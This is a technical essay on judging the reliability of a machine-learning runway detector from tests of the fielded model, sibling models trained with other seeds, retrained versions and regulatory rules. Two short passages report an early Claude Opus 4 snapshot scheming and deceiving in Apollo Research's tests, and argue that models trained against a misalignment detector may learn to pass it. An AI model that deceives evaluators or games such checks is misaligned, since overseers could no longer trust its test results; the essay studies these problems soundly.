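When all twenty siblings miss an approach, the cause is probably something they share. The training images may contain too few similar examples, or the labellers may have made the same mistake throughout. The requirement may be unclear, for example about whether a vehicle with two wheels on the runway's edge counts as being on the runway. Sometimes the label on the test image is wrong and the siblings are right. Or the task may be too hard for any model of this design, for instance because the camera cannot resolve a small vehicle at that distance. Training with a new seed would probably not help in any of these cases. Twenty failures out of twenty give 95% confidence that θ for that approach is at least 0.86.

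A miss by only one sibling is more likely to be an accident of that training run. But it is weak evidence that the approach is easy for other models, since one failure in twenty is compatible with a θ of up to about 0.25. Many such isolated misses in similar conditions, each by a different sibling, would suggest that the training data do not determine how a model should behave there. Adding images of those conditions might then make the procedure more dependable, but the new model would need its own tests.

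The fielded model can also have isolated failures that none of its siblings share. Only tests of the fielded model itself can reveal those.

### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

The comparisons so far require labelled demands, but an aircraft camera can record far more approaches than people can label. Disagreements between siblings can be counted without labels, and Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that they sometimes indicate how often the siblings are wrong. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds, and the rate at which two networks disagreed was close to their test error.

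Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average over training runs if the siblings are *calibrated* as a group. For the runway network, this means that among images that a share q of the models classify as "occupied", a share q are occupied.

1. Take the images that a share q of models call "occupied". Two randomly chosen models disagree on such an image when one says "occupied" and the other "empty", which has probability 2q(1 − q).
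2. By calibration, a share q of these images are occupied, and a random model gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are empty, and it gets those wrong with probability q. The total error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).
3. The rates match for every value of q, so they match overall.

If the siblings are only roughly calibrated, the gap between the two rates is at most a calibration error that Jiang and colleagues define. They also found that, for networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the two rates roughly matched after most changes of image style, such as from artworks to cartoons, but not from photographs to cartoons.

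Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Assuming that calibration carries over from old data is also risky, because they found that calibration gets worse as the siblings disagree more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels but think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

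Results from the other studies show how far the two rates can differ.

| Models and test data | Average error | Disagreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, different starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| D'Amour and colleagues, the same models on objects in unusual settings | 74.1% | 50.9% |
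| Zhou and colleagues, BoolQ | 15.0% | 5.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, COPA | 26.8% | 32.4% |

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains the mismatch on tasks with two answers. Two models disagree on a demand with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so the overall disagreement rate is 2(p − E[θ²]). A demand on which every sibling fails therefore adds to the error rate but not to the disagreement rate. Disagreement equals the error rate p only if E[θ²]/p is one half, meaning that a second sibling fails on half of the demands the first failed on. That share was 83% on BoolQ, where disagreement was far below the error rate, and 40% on COPA, where disagreement was above it.

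Even when the calibration condition holds, the method estimates the average error over seeds, E[L(S)], not the fielded model's own error, L(s). Jiang and colleagues found that a single pair of networks usually came close to the average in their experiments, but their theorem does not explain why. The method is not precise enough for the runway limit either. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap between error and disagreement was 3 percentage points, thirty times the permitted miss rate. The estimate would also combine misses with false alarms, while the limit applies only to misses.

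Two models' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, because they cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. This bound requires no calibration. If the fielded model and a sibling disagree on 0.4% of approaches, their average error rate is at least 0.2%, though either model could account for most of the errors. Low disagreement does not rule out a high error rate, because both models could make the same errors.

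The developer can find some of the fielded model's failures by having people label the approaches on which it disagrees with its siblings. If two models disagree on 0.4% of 100,000 unlabelled approaches, there are only 400 to label. At least one model is wrong on each of them, and the label shows which. To look for failures that all the models share, the developer also needs to label a random sample of the approaches on which they agree.

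## Carrying evidence across retraining and other changes

The siblings compared so far differ from the fielded model only in their seed, but an assessor may also receive results from models that differ in other ways. For example, the runway developer might fly trials with one version of the network, retrain it on more images, and then compress it to fit the aircraft's computer. Results from the first version count as evidence for the final version only if the developer can show how much the network's answers changed between the two.

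### Five kinds of change

| Change | What the assessor needs before old results count | What the developer must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiling the same weights for another processor | Identical answers on the old test inputs | Timing tests and checks on the aircraft's computer |
| Compressing the network by rounding or removing weights | A measured limit on how often the answers change | The accuracy test and any formal proof |
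| Training on from an earlier saved version (a checkpoint) | The same limit, measured between the checkpoint and the final version | All acceptance tests |
| Fine-tuning on new examples | The same limit, including in conditions that the new examples do not cover | All acceptance tests, including those for abilities that should not have changed |
| Retraining from the start | Old results describe a different model, so they support only claims about the procedure | Everything, on demands that are absent from the new training data |

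Recompiling is the mildest change because it affects only rounding, which can alter an answer only when two of the network's scores are almost equal. A late checkpoint probably resembles the final model more closely than a sibling does, since Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances late in training rarely led to a different solution. But the checkpoint and the final model are not exchangeable, because their order carries information: the developer kept training after the checkpoint in the hope of changing the model.

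A sensible developer who retrains a model on data from service will include the approaches that the old model missed. Those approaches can then no longer serve as test demands, and a test set without them may be easier than the original.

### Comparing answers instead of repeating tests

If a new version fails on a demand, either the old version failed on it too or the two versions gave different answers. The new version's failure probability is therefore at most the old version's plus the rate at which their answers differ.

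Suppose the original runway network completed 10,000 demands without a miss, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its failure probability. The compressed version then agrees with it on another 10,000 demands, which gives the same bound on their rate of disagreement. Adding the two bounds limits the compressed version's failure probability to 6 in 10,000, but with only 90% confidence, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the developer still has the original recordings, running the compressed version on them is better, because a run with no misses gives a bound of 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

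Comparison is more useful for flight trials, which the developer cannot simply rerun. Suppose the original network flew 400 staged approaches without a failure. The developer feeds the recorded images to the compressed version and compares its answers with the original's at every moment. If the answers match throughout a flight and the new version is equally fast, the aircraft would have flown the same path, so the result carries over. If the answers differ at some point in two flights, the assessor can count both flights as failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 1.6%, compared with 0.7% for the original network and 5.8% from 50 new flights without a failure. The same check works for a sibling, but its answers are likely to differ in more flights.

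*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to a statistical guarantee of robustness. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the network gives that answer on at least a share p > ½ of noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

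To certify a modified network, Ugare and colleagues measure ζ, an upper limit on how often it disagrees with the original on the noisy copies. The guaranteed distance becomes σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ), as long as p − ζ is above one half. With σ = 1, p = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the distance falls only from 1.28 to 1.23. If a sibling disagreed with the original on 30% of the copies, the distance would fall to 0.25.

The method saves samples because a rare event takes fewer of them to measure to a given precision. Estimating a share to within half a percentage point with 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true share is 5%, and 216,900 if it is 50%. In the experiments, the average ζ was 0.010 or less after the team rounded the weights to 8 bits or removed the smallest 10% of them. Certification was up to 4.1 times faster than starting again. The chances of error in the two estimates add up, so the assessor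 has to allow for both. The guarantee covers only a system that takes the vote over noisy copies in service, which multiplies the computing needed for each image.

### Reusing a formal proof

A proof about one network does not prove anything about another, however similar, but a verifier can reuse the way the proof split the inputs. In the earlier example of branch and bound, the output was 0.35 − a − b. The verifier failed on the full range of inputs, then succeeded after splitting the range of y at 0.5. Suppose compression changes 0.35 to 0.34. A verifier that begins with the old split proves the property after checking two cases instead of three, because it skips the full range and the output is at least 0.04 in each half. If compression had changed 0.35 to 0.29, the verifier would have had to divide the halves further.

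*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool built on this principle. IVAN stores the tree of splits from the original proof, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from the remaining tree. It then checks every remaining case on the new network, so a reported proof is as sound as one made from scratch. The property must be the same for both networks, and they must have the same architecture because the splits refer to particular neurons.

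IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than a fresh proof on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In the best case, it cut the proof time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The largest network tested had only 9,508 neurons. The table shows IVAN's speedup for each image classifier, where a figure below 1 means it was slower than a fresh proof.

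| Network | Weights rounded to 16 bits | Rounded to 8 bits | Every weight perturbed by 2% | By 5% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

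With a 10% perturbation, the old splits hindered verification on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues also proved that, for changes confined to the last layer, the old splits are certain to be enough if the change is no larger than a certain bound. The bound is the margin by which the original proof succeeded, divided by the largest signal that can reach that layer and by a constant that depends on the property. If the original proof only just succeeded, the guarantee therefore covers only small changes.

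Siblings are far outside this range. They start from unrelated random weights, and a neuron in one usually has a different role from the neuron in the same position in another, so a split that worked for one does not help in choosing splits for the other. A developer who has verified the fielded model should expect verifying a sibling to take as much work as the first verification did.

Other methods have similar limits. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this kind of reuse as applying to networks with the same architecture and similar parameters. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also uses failed proofs, by looking for a counterexample first in the branch where the old network had one. Its gains also depend on the size of the change. *Incremental Neural Network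 Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead keeps the network fixed and reuses what the verifier learned from one property when checking the next, which suits an assessor with many properties to verify on a single fielded model.

### Confidence that the new version is no worse

Developers often argue less formally that a new version must be at least as good as the old one, which has a long clean record. French railway law similarly requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much confidence such an argument justifies. An assessor states a probability c that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's, and gives some opinion about the old system. As in the work by Zhao and colleagues on perfection,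 the calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits those statements.

Suppose the old system's failure probability is known to be exactly 0.001, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse (c = 90%). Before any test, the new system's average failure probability could be as high as 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.10. It could be this high because the assessor leaves a 10% chance that the new system is worse and has not said how much worse, so it might fail every time.

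A few successful demands rule out such extremes. In the next example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001. The table gives the new system's highest average failure probability consistent with the assessor's opinion and the test.

| Clean demands on the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
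| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

The belief helps a great deal after ten demands, which on their own would give a 95% upper bound of 26%. But the figure never falls below 0.001, however long the test, because the assessor's opinion is compatible with an old system at exactly 0.001 and a new one that is exactly as good. Testing the new system alone on 10,000 demands without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0003. So the argument from the old system is useful when the new one has had little testing, but later it can give a more pessimistic figure than the new system's tests would alone.

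A fuller opinion about the old system lowers this floor without removing it. Littlewood and colleagues represent that opinion with a beta distribution with an average of about 0.001. If the assessor is 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one, the new system's average failure probability cannot be shown to be below 1.05 in 10,000. At 99%, the floor is 0.10 in 10,000. The assessor's remaining doubt could apply to the very cases in which the old system was at its best, and its excellent record would then be no evidence about the new one.

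With a slightly different distribution and an assessor 90% confident that the new system was no worse, 100,000 failure-free demands supported a figure of 1.14 in 10,000. The classical zero-failure formula needs 40,394 to support the same figure at 99% confidence. When the assessor was certain that the new system was no worse, 100,000 demands supported 0.26 in 10,000, for which the classical formula needs about 175,000. These comparisons are loose, because the classical formula gives a confidence limit and the other method bounds an average, but they show that a 10% doubt can make the other method need more demands than the classical formula instead of fewer.

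Even certainty does not justify using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. In the last example, doing so would give an average of 0.09 in 10,000 after 100,000 clean demands, about a third of the figure that Littlewood and colleagues could defend, so the choice is less cautious than it looks. It gives too little weight to the possibility that the old system was poor and the new one is only just good enough to survive the test.

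#### Where the confidence could come from

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, examine what kinds of evidence could justify a claim of improvement. The strongest is the addition of a safety monitor that can act independently. If the developer keeps the runway network unchanged and adds a radar that can also raise the alarm, the combined system can miss only vehicles that the network alone would have missed, unless the connection between them is faulty. Fixing known defects is weaker evidence, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Building the new system with better methods is weaker still, because a better process can produce an unusually poor result.

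Evidence about a network carries over less well when the network is retrained, even to fix known misses, because training changes all the weights at once. A multi-seed study can help estimate how likely the new model is to be at least as good as the old one. Suppose that adding training images lowers the average failure probability by one standard deviation of the spread between seeds. If both models are random draws and the spreads follow bell curves of equal width, the new model will be at least as good as the old one only about 76% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take an improvement of about 2.3 standard deviations. The probability is lower still if the old model was the best of a batch.

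Salako and colleagues illustrate the effect of doubt with a self-driving car that has covered many miles in City A without a fatal event and is about to move to City B. For each city, the company is 90% confident that the risk is at most one fatal event in 10 billion miles. It wants 95% confidence that the risk in City B is at most one in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. If it ignores the evidence from City A, it needs 75.5 million miles in City B without a fatal event. If it includes that evidence, the paper's formulas give the following requirements.

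| Clean miles in City A | 80% sure that B is no worse | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 88 million | 44 million | None |
| 460 million | 92 million | 17 million | None |
| 7.55 billion | 164 million | 87 million | None |

At 99% confidence, the record in City A is enough by itself. At 95%, it never removes the need for driving in City B, and it helps most at 460 million miles. At 80%, the company would do better to leave City A out of the calculation.

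In the last row, more good evidence from City A increases the work needed in City B, which looks absurd. It happens because a very long clean record suggests that the car is almost perfectly safe in City A. Under the least favourable prior, the remaining doubt falls on that case, and a car that is almost perfect in City A is just too dangerous to meet the claim in City B. Salako and colleagues expect the objection that experience would rarely support such a belief, but nothing the company has stated excludes it. They recommend looking for neglected evidence that would exclude it, and warn against choosing whichever form of the claim gives the best answer.

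Doubt accumulates over repeated updates. If an assessor is 90% sure at each of five updates that the new version is no worse than the last, their confidence that the fifth version is no worse than the original could be as low as 50%.

### Rules that let approval cross to another model

Regulators outside aviation have written rules for some of these changes. None of the three that follow governs the approval of an airliner's software.

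The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a new device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned modification, which should be specific and few in number
- a protocol for developing and testing the modifications, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
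- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA authorises the plan only as part of the device's own authorisation. The manufacturer can then release a modified version without a new submission if the plan covers the modification and the manufacturer follows the protocol. A retrained model that misses its performance criteria deviates from the plan, and releasing it would probably require a new submission. The FDA's August 2025 edition recommends the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in a law firm's summary of that edition, stress that manufacturers must implement the changes exactly as authorised.

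The FDA therefore approves both a product and a procedure for changing it, but each new model must still pass its own tests. A variance report would fit well in such a submission because it could show that the plan is workable, with retrained models usually meeting the acceptance criteria, but it would not replace the test of any one model. The guidance also limits the drift that comes with repeated updates. Manufacturers of many devices gain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA cleared, without any changes later made under the plan.

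The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market, and a new one after a substantial modification. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation, which must also explain how the system will stay in compliance. For updates that the provider trains separately, the more relevant provision is the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. As with the FDA's plans, the assessment covers a product together with its planned changes. But providers assess many kinds of high-risk system themselves, so an authority may not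 have approved the plan.

The third rule concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and helps developers show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can claim an exemption by showing that the model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply. The comparison uses benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture, which a developer usually knows only for its own models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of models that are "similarly safe or safer" also need not publish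 summaries of their safety reports.

| Rule | Main conditions | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The FDA authorised the plan with the device, and the new version meets criteria fixed in advance | A product and a procedure for changing it |
| EU AI Act, pre-determined changes | The provider specified the changes at the initial assessment and documented how the system will stay compliant | A product and its planned changes |
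| EU Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" | A compliant reference model, comparable benchmark results and similar characteristics | One product, partly on evidence about another |

The Code's provision comes closest to using siblings as evidence, and it has the same weakness. Siblings normally have similar benchmark scores and an identical architecture, yet D'Amour and colleagues found that such models can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. The FDA's rule avoids this problem by requiring tests of every version that goes into use.

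### Large language models and their snapshots

Multi-seed studies of full training are rarely practical for the largest models. For example, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released the Pythia language models for research in 2023. Training the largest, with 12 billion parameters, took about 72,300 hours of processor time on A100 graphics chips. Training twenty more copies with different seeds would have taken more than 1.4 million hours, and the model was already small compared with commercial ones. The later PolyPythias study trained Pythia models with ten seeds, but only up to 410 million parameters.

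Developers of such models therefore rely on evidence from checkpoints, also called snapshots. Testing by outside experts takes weeks, so it often has to begin before training ends. The developer then has to explain what the results mean for the version it releases.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report from May 2025, describes how the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed this largely to a fault in that snapshot, which was too ready to follow harmful instructions, and said that other tests showed substantial improvement in the released model. If that explanation is right, Apollo's figures do not describe the released model, and the case for releasing it depends on those other tests.

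A favourable result would need the same treatment. If an early snapshot had shown almost no deception, further training could still have introduced some, so the developer would still have needed to test the final version. How far a result carries over also depends on what the developer did between the two versions. After a short final stage of safety training, an earlier measurement of factual knowledge may still be almost accurate, but an earlier measurement of how often the model refuses harmful requests will not be, because that stage is meant to change those refusals.

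Failures found on a snapshot remain useful as test cases for the released model, as siblings' failures do, especially since a late snapshot usually shares its pre-trained network with the release. Rerunning the prompts that made the snapshot fail takes much less time than the original search. For tests that are too slow to repeat in full, such as trials with human experts, the developer can repeat a random sample on the released model and check whether the results agree.

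## Building the release and the safety argument

A developer can prepare for an assessor's questions about how sibling models trained from other seeds relate to the product. The developer can deploy several siblings together, decide before training how to choose a model, give different aircraft different models, or change the training so that siblings differ less. Each option makes a multi-seed study more relevant to the deployed system but also has drawbacks.

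### Fielding several siblings together

If every aircraft carries several siblings that vote on each image, the siblings form an *ensemble* and are all part of the product. Draft standard ED-324, as SAE International and EUROCAE describe it, allows one or more models and the data processing they need to count as a single entity for assurance. The ensemble is then the fielded model, and the developer has to test it as a whole to measure its failure probability.

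That probability depends on the voting rule. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules, which accept a detection if any model makes it, if at least half do, or if all do. The table applies them to three siblings from each of the invented procedures used earlier to illustrate shared failures. A single model from any of these procedures misses 1,000 of every million occupied runways.

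| Demands that can defeat a model | Misses per million if any one model can raise the alarm | If two must agree | If all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demands, each with chance 0.001 | 0.001 | 3 | 2,997 |
| 1% of demands, each with chance 0.1 | 10 | 280 | 2,710 |
| 0.1% of demands, with certainty | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first rule misses least, but it also raises a false alarm whenever any model does. No rule helps in the last row, where all siblings fail together. Nagao and Machida show more generally that voting cannot recover an object that every model gets wrong or lose one that every model gets right. In the early trial of five siblings, 3 approaches were missed by all five and 23 by at least one, so any such vote would miss between 3 and 23. A simple majority would miss only the 3, few enough to pass a 10,000-demand test. But a developer who picks the voting rule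 after seeing these results needs to test it on new demands.

Voting can also make results worse. If each sibling independently fails a given demand with probability 0.6, a majority of three fails it with probability 0.65. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. These were different language models, not siblings, so weaker members may explain part of the gap.

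An ensemble still depends on chance, because other seeds would have produced a different one. Banerjee and colleagues built 500 ensembles of each of several sizes from their image classifiers. With three members, accuracy averaged 91.85% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points; with twenty, it averaged 92.17% with a standard deviation of 0.11. Ensembles of twenty still disagreed with an ensemble of 800 on about 77 of 8,000 images. A variance report on individual models trained with different seeds does not describe the average or the spread of ensembles.

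Running five networks also takes about five times as much computation as running one, and the aircraft's computer may not have the capacity. A developer can avoid this through *distillation*, which means training one network to imitate the outputs of others. *FLMNet* (2026), a study of predicting clicks on advertisements, used distillation to give one network the benefit of several seeds. Further training on the original labels did not give the same benefit. The imitating network has new weights, so tests of the networks it imitates do not cover it.

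### A selection rule fixed before training

A less demanding design is to write down, before any training starts, how the fielded model will be chosen. EASA already asks applicants to set requirements in advance for selecting the model and initialising its weights, and to state how much variance they will accept.

The rule could be to pick a model at random, which keeps the released model exchangeable with the others. It could also be to pick the best of twenty on a validation set, but that model then needs a test on fresh demands. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) notes that candidate models may each be best on a different requirement. A rule for the runway model therefore has to specify how many extra false alarms to accept for one fewer miss, and what the developer will do if the chosen model fails its test.

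The main weakness is that a developer could try many seeds privately and then write a rule that picks the best one. The authority can prevent this by supplying the seed after the developer has frozen the code and data.

### Why a repeatable run may not be typical

A fixed seed, which some developers offer as a solution, can make training repeatable but does not lower the chance of a bad model. If the software is fully deterministic, running it again with seed 42 produces the same weights, so an auditor can check that the archived model came from the recorded code and data. The second run adds no information about other seeds. If 10% of seeds yield a bad model, seed 42 has a 10% chance of being one of them, and if it is, every run with it will produce the same bad model.

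The same confusion can lead a developer to run one seed twenty times and report a standard deviation of zero. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) warn in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* that removing randomness in this way restricts conclusions to a single training configuration on a single test set. A fixed seed alone does not satisfy EASA's request for evidence that training is reproducible. The methods EASA suggests include resampling the data to estimate how much models of the chosen type vary.

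Fixing only part of the randomness removes little of the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five language models and compared their final loss, a measure of prediction error. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Groups of five are too small to rank these figures, but varying either source alone produced most of the spread.

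### Different models in different aircraft

If each aircraft carries a model trained from a different seed, the average over seeds approximates the average over the fleet, and the variance across seeds describes the variation within the fleet. A rare condition that makes one model fail may not affect others, so the whole fleet is less likely to fail under it.

Individual aircraft can still be unsafe. The earlier procedure produces models with a failure probability of 0.0005 in 90% of cases and 0.005 in the other 10%. In a fleet of 100 aircraft, about ten would carry a bad model, and anyone who regularly flew on one of them would face five times the permitted risk. There is also a 30% chance that twelve or more aircraft have bad models, which would put the fleet's average over the limit of 0.001.

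An authority that applies the limit to each aircraft would need a test result for each of the 100 weights files. Recorded demands make the computing manageable, but the developer would also have to control 100 configurations and investigate faults in each. Pilots who change aircraft might find that the warnings behave differently.

### Training that narrows the spread

A developer can also try to make siblings more alike. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of neural network classifiers to predict properties of chemicals. The two networks in each pair were trained on different random resamples of the same data, so they differed in more than their seeds. Across nine datasets, their accuracies typically differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test items.

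They compared several remedies:

- Averaging five networks trained on different resamples, known as bagging, cut disagreement by 40% to 54% at five times the training cost.
- Training two networks together, with a penalty whenever their predictions differed, roughly doubled the cost. On one dataset it reduced disagreement from 16.1% to 5.7%.
- Averaging five networks that shared a resample and differed only in their seeds had no consistent effect.

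The last result concerns changes in the data. An ensemble of seeds can still reduce differences between seeds, as Banerjee and colleagues found.

Models that agree more are not necessarily safer. Prastalo and Jablonka's rule for setting the penalty allowed accuracy to fall by up to 2 percentage points, which is twenty times the permitted runway miss rate. A runway developer who used this method would need a much tighter rule, and would have to repeat the multi-seed study because the method changes the training procedure.

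### An acceptance test that uses both kinds of evidence

A short calculation can combine a test of one model with a study of models trained with other seeds. Suppose 10% of training runs yield a bad model, meaning one over the limit, and the acceptance test passes 10% of bad models and 98% of good ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 yield bad models, of which 10 pass, and 900 yield good models, of which 882 pass. The developer accepts 892 models, and 10 of them, or 1.1%, are bad.

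With b for the share of bad runs, the share of accepted models that are bad is

0.10b / [0.10b + 0.98(1 − b)]

| Runs that yield a bad model | Accepted models that are bad | Average runs per accepted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.12 |
| 30% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9.3% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 48% | 5.3 |

The test is the same in every row. Reducing bad runs from 10% to 1% helps about as much as improving the test so that it lets through 1% of bad models instead of 10%.

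The test's length and the number of misses it allows determine its pass rates, but b is a property of the training procedure, and only a multi-seed study can measure it. Twenty siblings are too few to measure it precisely. If long tests show that 2 of the 20 are bad, b could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 32%, and the share of accepted models that are bad could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4.5%. With 20 bad siblings out of 200, the range for that share narrows to between 0.7% and 1.8%. If the developer ran only the acceptance test on the siblings, some of the failures will be good models, because the test rejects 2% of good models. Two failures in twenty then suggest that b is about 9%.

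The size of the test needed to pass 10% of bad models and 98% of good ones depends on how far apart their failure probabilities are. If bad models miss 1% of demands and good ones miss about 1 in 11,000, a test of 230 demands with no misses allowed is enough. If bad models are just over the runway limit and good ones have half that failure probability, the test needs about 32,000 demands and can allow 24 misses. Real procedures also produce models in between, so the two-group calculation is a simplification.

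The 1.1% figure applies to the fielded model only if that model was exchangeable with its siblings before the test and the test stayed separate from training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on AI alignment, uses a similar calculation to explain why the separation matters. Suppose 90% of training runs yield a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, and a test passes 10% of misaligned models and 90% of aligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another, half of the accepted models are misaligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, misaligned models may learn to pass too, and the misaligned share could return to 90%. Similarly, a runway developer who trained on the acceptance demands could accept nearly every model, 10% of them bad.

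Keeping a test out of training has drawbacks. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, notes that what a developer leaves out of training affects both the cost of retraining and the ability to measure alignment. EASA warns that changing the data or settings after a test may invalidate the test set, so each retry may also need new test data.

The developer has to report every rejected model, because earlier failures can raise the chance that a model that passes is bad. A commenter on the first essay objected that attempts may succeed or fail together. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that 1% or 19% of runs are bad, which averages 10%. If the first model passes, the chance that it is bad is 1.1%, as before. If two models fail and the third passes, the chance is 2.3%, because the failures suggest the higher figure is correct.

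By the same calculation, if all 100 aircraft carry one accepted model, there is a 1.1% chance that they all have a bad one. In a mixed fleet, where each aircraft carries a separately accepted model, there is a 68% chance that at least one has a bad model, but almost no chance that most do. The expected number of aircraft with a bad model is the same in both cases.

### The argument for the runway network

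Published safety cases for machine learning can serve as templates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for the network in a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. It follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Holloway and Graydon use the term *warrant* for the reason an argument's premises are enough to establish its conclusion.

The argument should first describe the network's role in the aircraft, because the safety assessment relied on that role to set the limit of one miss in 1,000. For example, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system in which other components check the runway detector's output for geometric consistency and compare it with satellite and radio guidance. A network without such checks might need a stricter limit.

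The conclusion of the main argument is that the weights file in the aircraft misses at most one occupied runway in 1,000 under its stated conditions of use. The premises could be as follows, with invented results.

1. The developer tested the converted file that the aircraft loads. The configuration records give the same hash for both.
2. That file missed 2 of 10,000 demands, and the test plan allowed four. The software verification results contain the outcome of each demand.
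3. The demands were independent, matched the conditions of use and had correct labels. The data records show how the team sampled them and who checked the labels.
4. Nobody used these demands to train or choose the model. The verification log shows who had access to them.

The argument works because a model over the limit would have at most a 3% chance of missing four or fewer of 10,000 such demands. The conclusion would still follow if the developer had never trained a sibling model. This fits the position of SAE International and EUROCAE that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

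Besides the usual records of planning, configuration management and quality assurance, the confidence argument uses two premises from the seed study.

1. The training procedure is stable. After the fielded model's test, the developer ran twenty siblings on the same demands. They averaged 1.5 misses with a standard deviation of 1.2, about what chance alone would produce, and none missed more than four.
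2. The fielded model was not a lucky draw. The authority supplied its seed after the developer had frozen the code and data, the development log lists every run, and two misses is an ordinary score among the siblings.

These premises are relevant because the fielded model's result would deserve more suspicion if most of its sibling models had failed, or if the developer had tried many models on the same demands. They do not tighten the bound in the main argument or show that the demands were sound.

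The developer might want to add that, before anyone tested the fielded model, it had about a 95% chance of passing because all twenty siblings passed. Any such number needs an explicit exchangeability premise, such as "The fielded model and its siblings share the same code, data, settings and conversion, and nobody chose its seed for its results." The 95% figure also depends on the assessor's prior for the share of models that pass. If the developer used the siblings to justify a shorter test, the main argument would depend on both assumptions, and the reviewer would have to examine them as closely as the test itself.

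### A faulty version

Suppose another developer argues from low variance instead. They trained twenty siblings, tested them on 10,000 validation demands, and then retrained the network on extra images to make the fielded model. The siblings' average miss rate was 0.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. Each row of the table gives a step in the argument, the mistake, and the document that would expose it.

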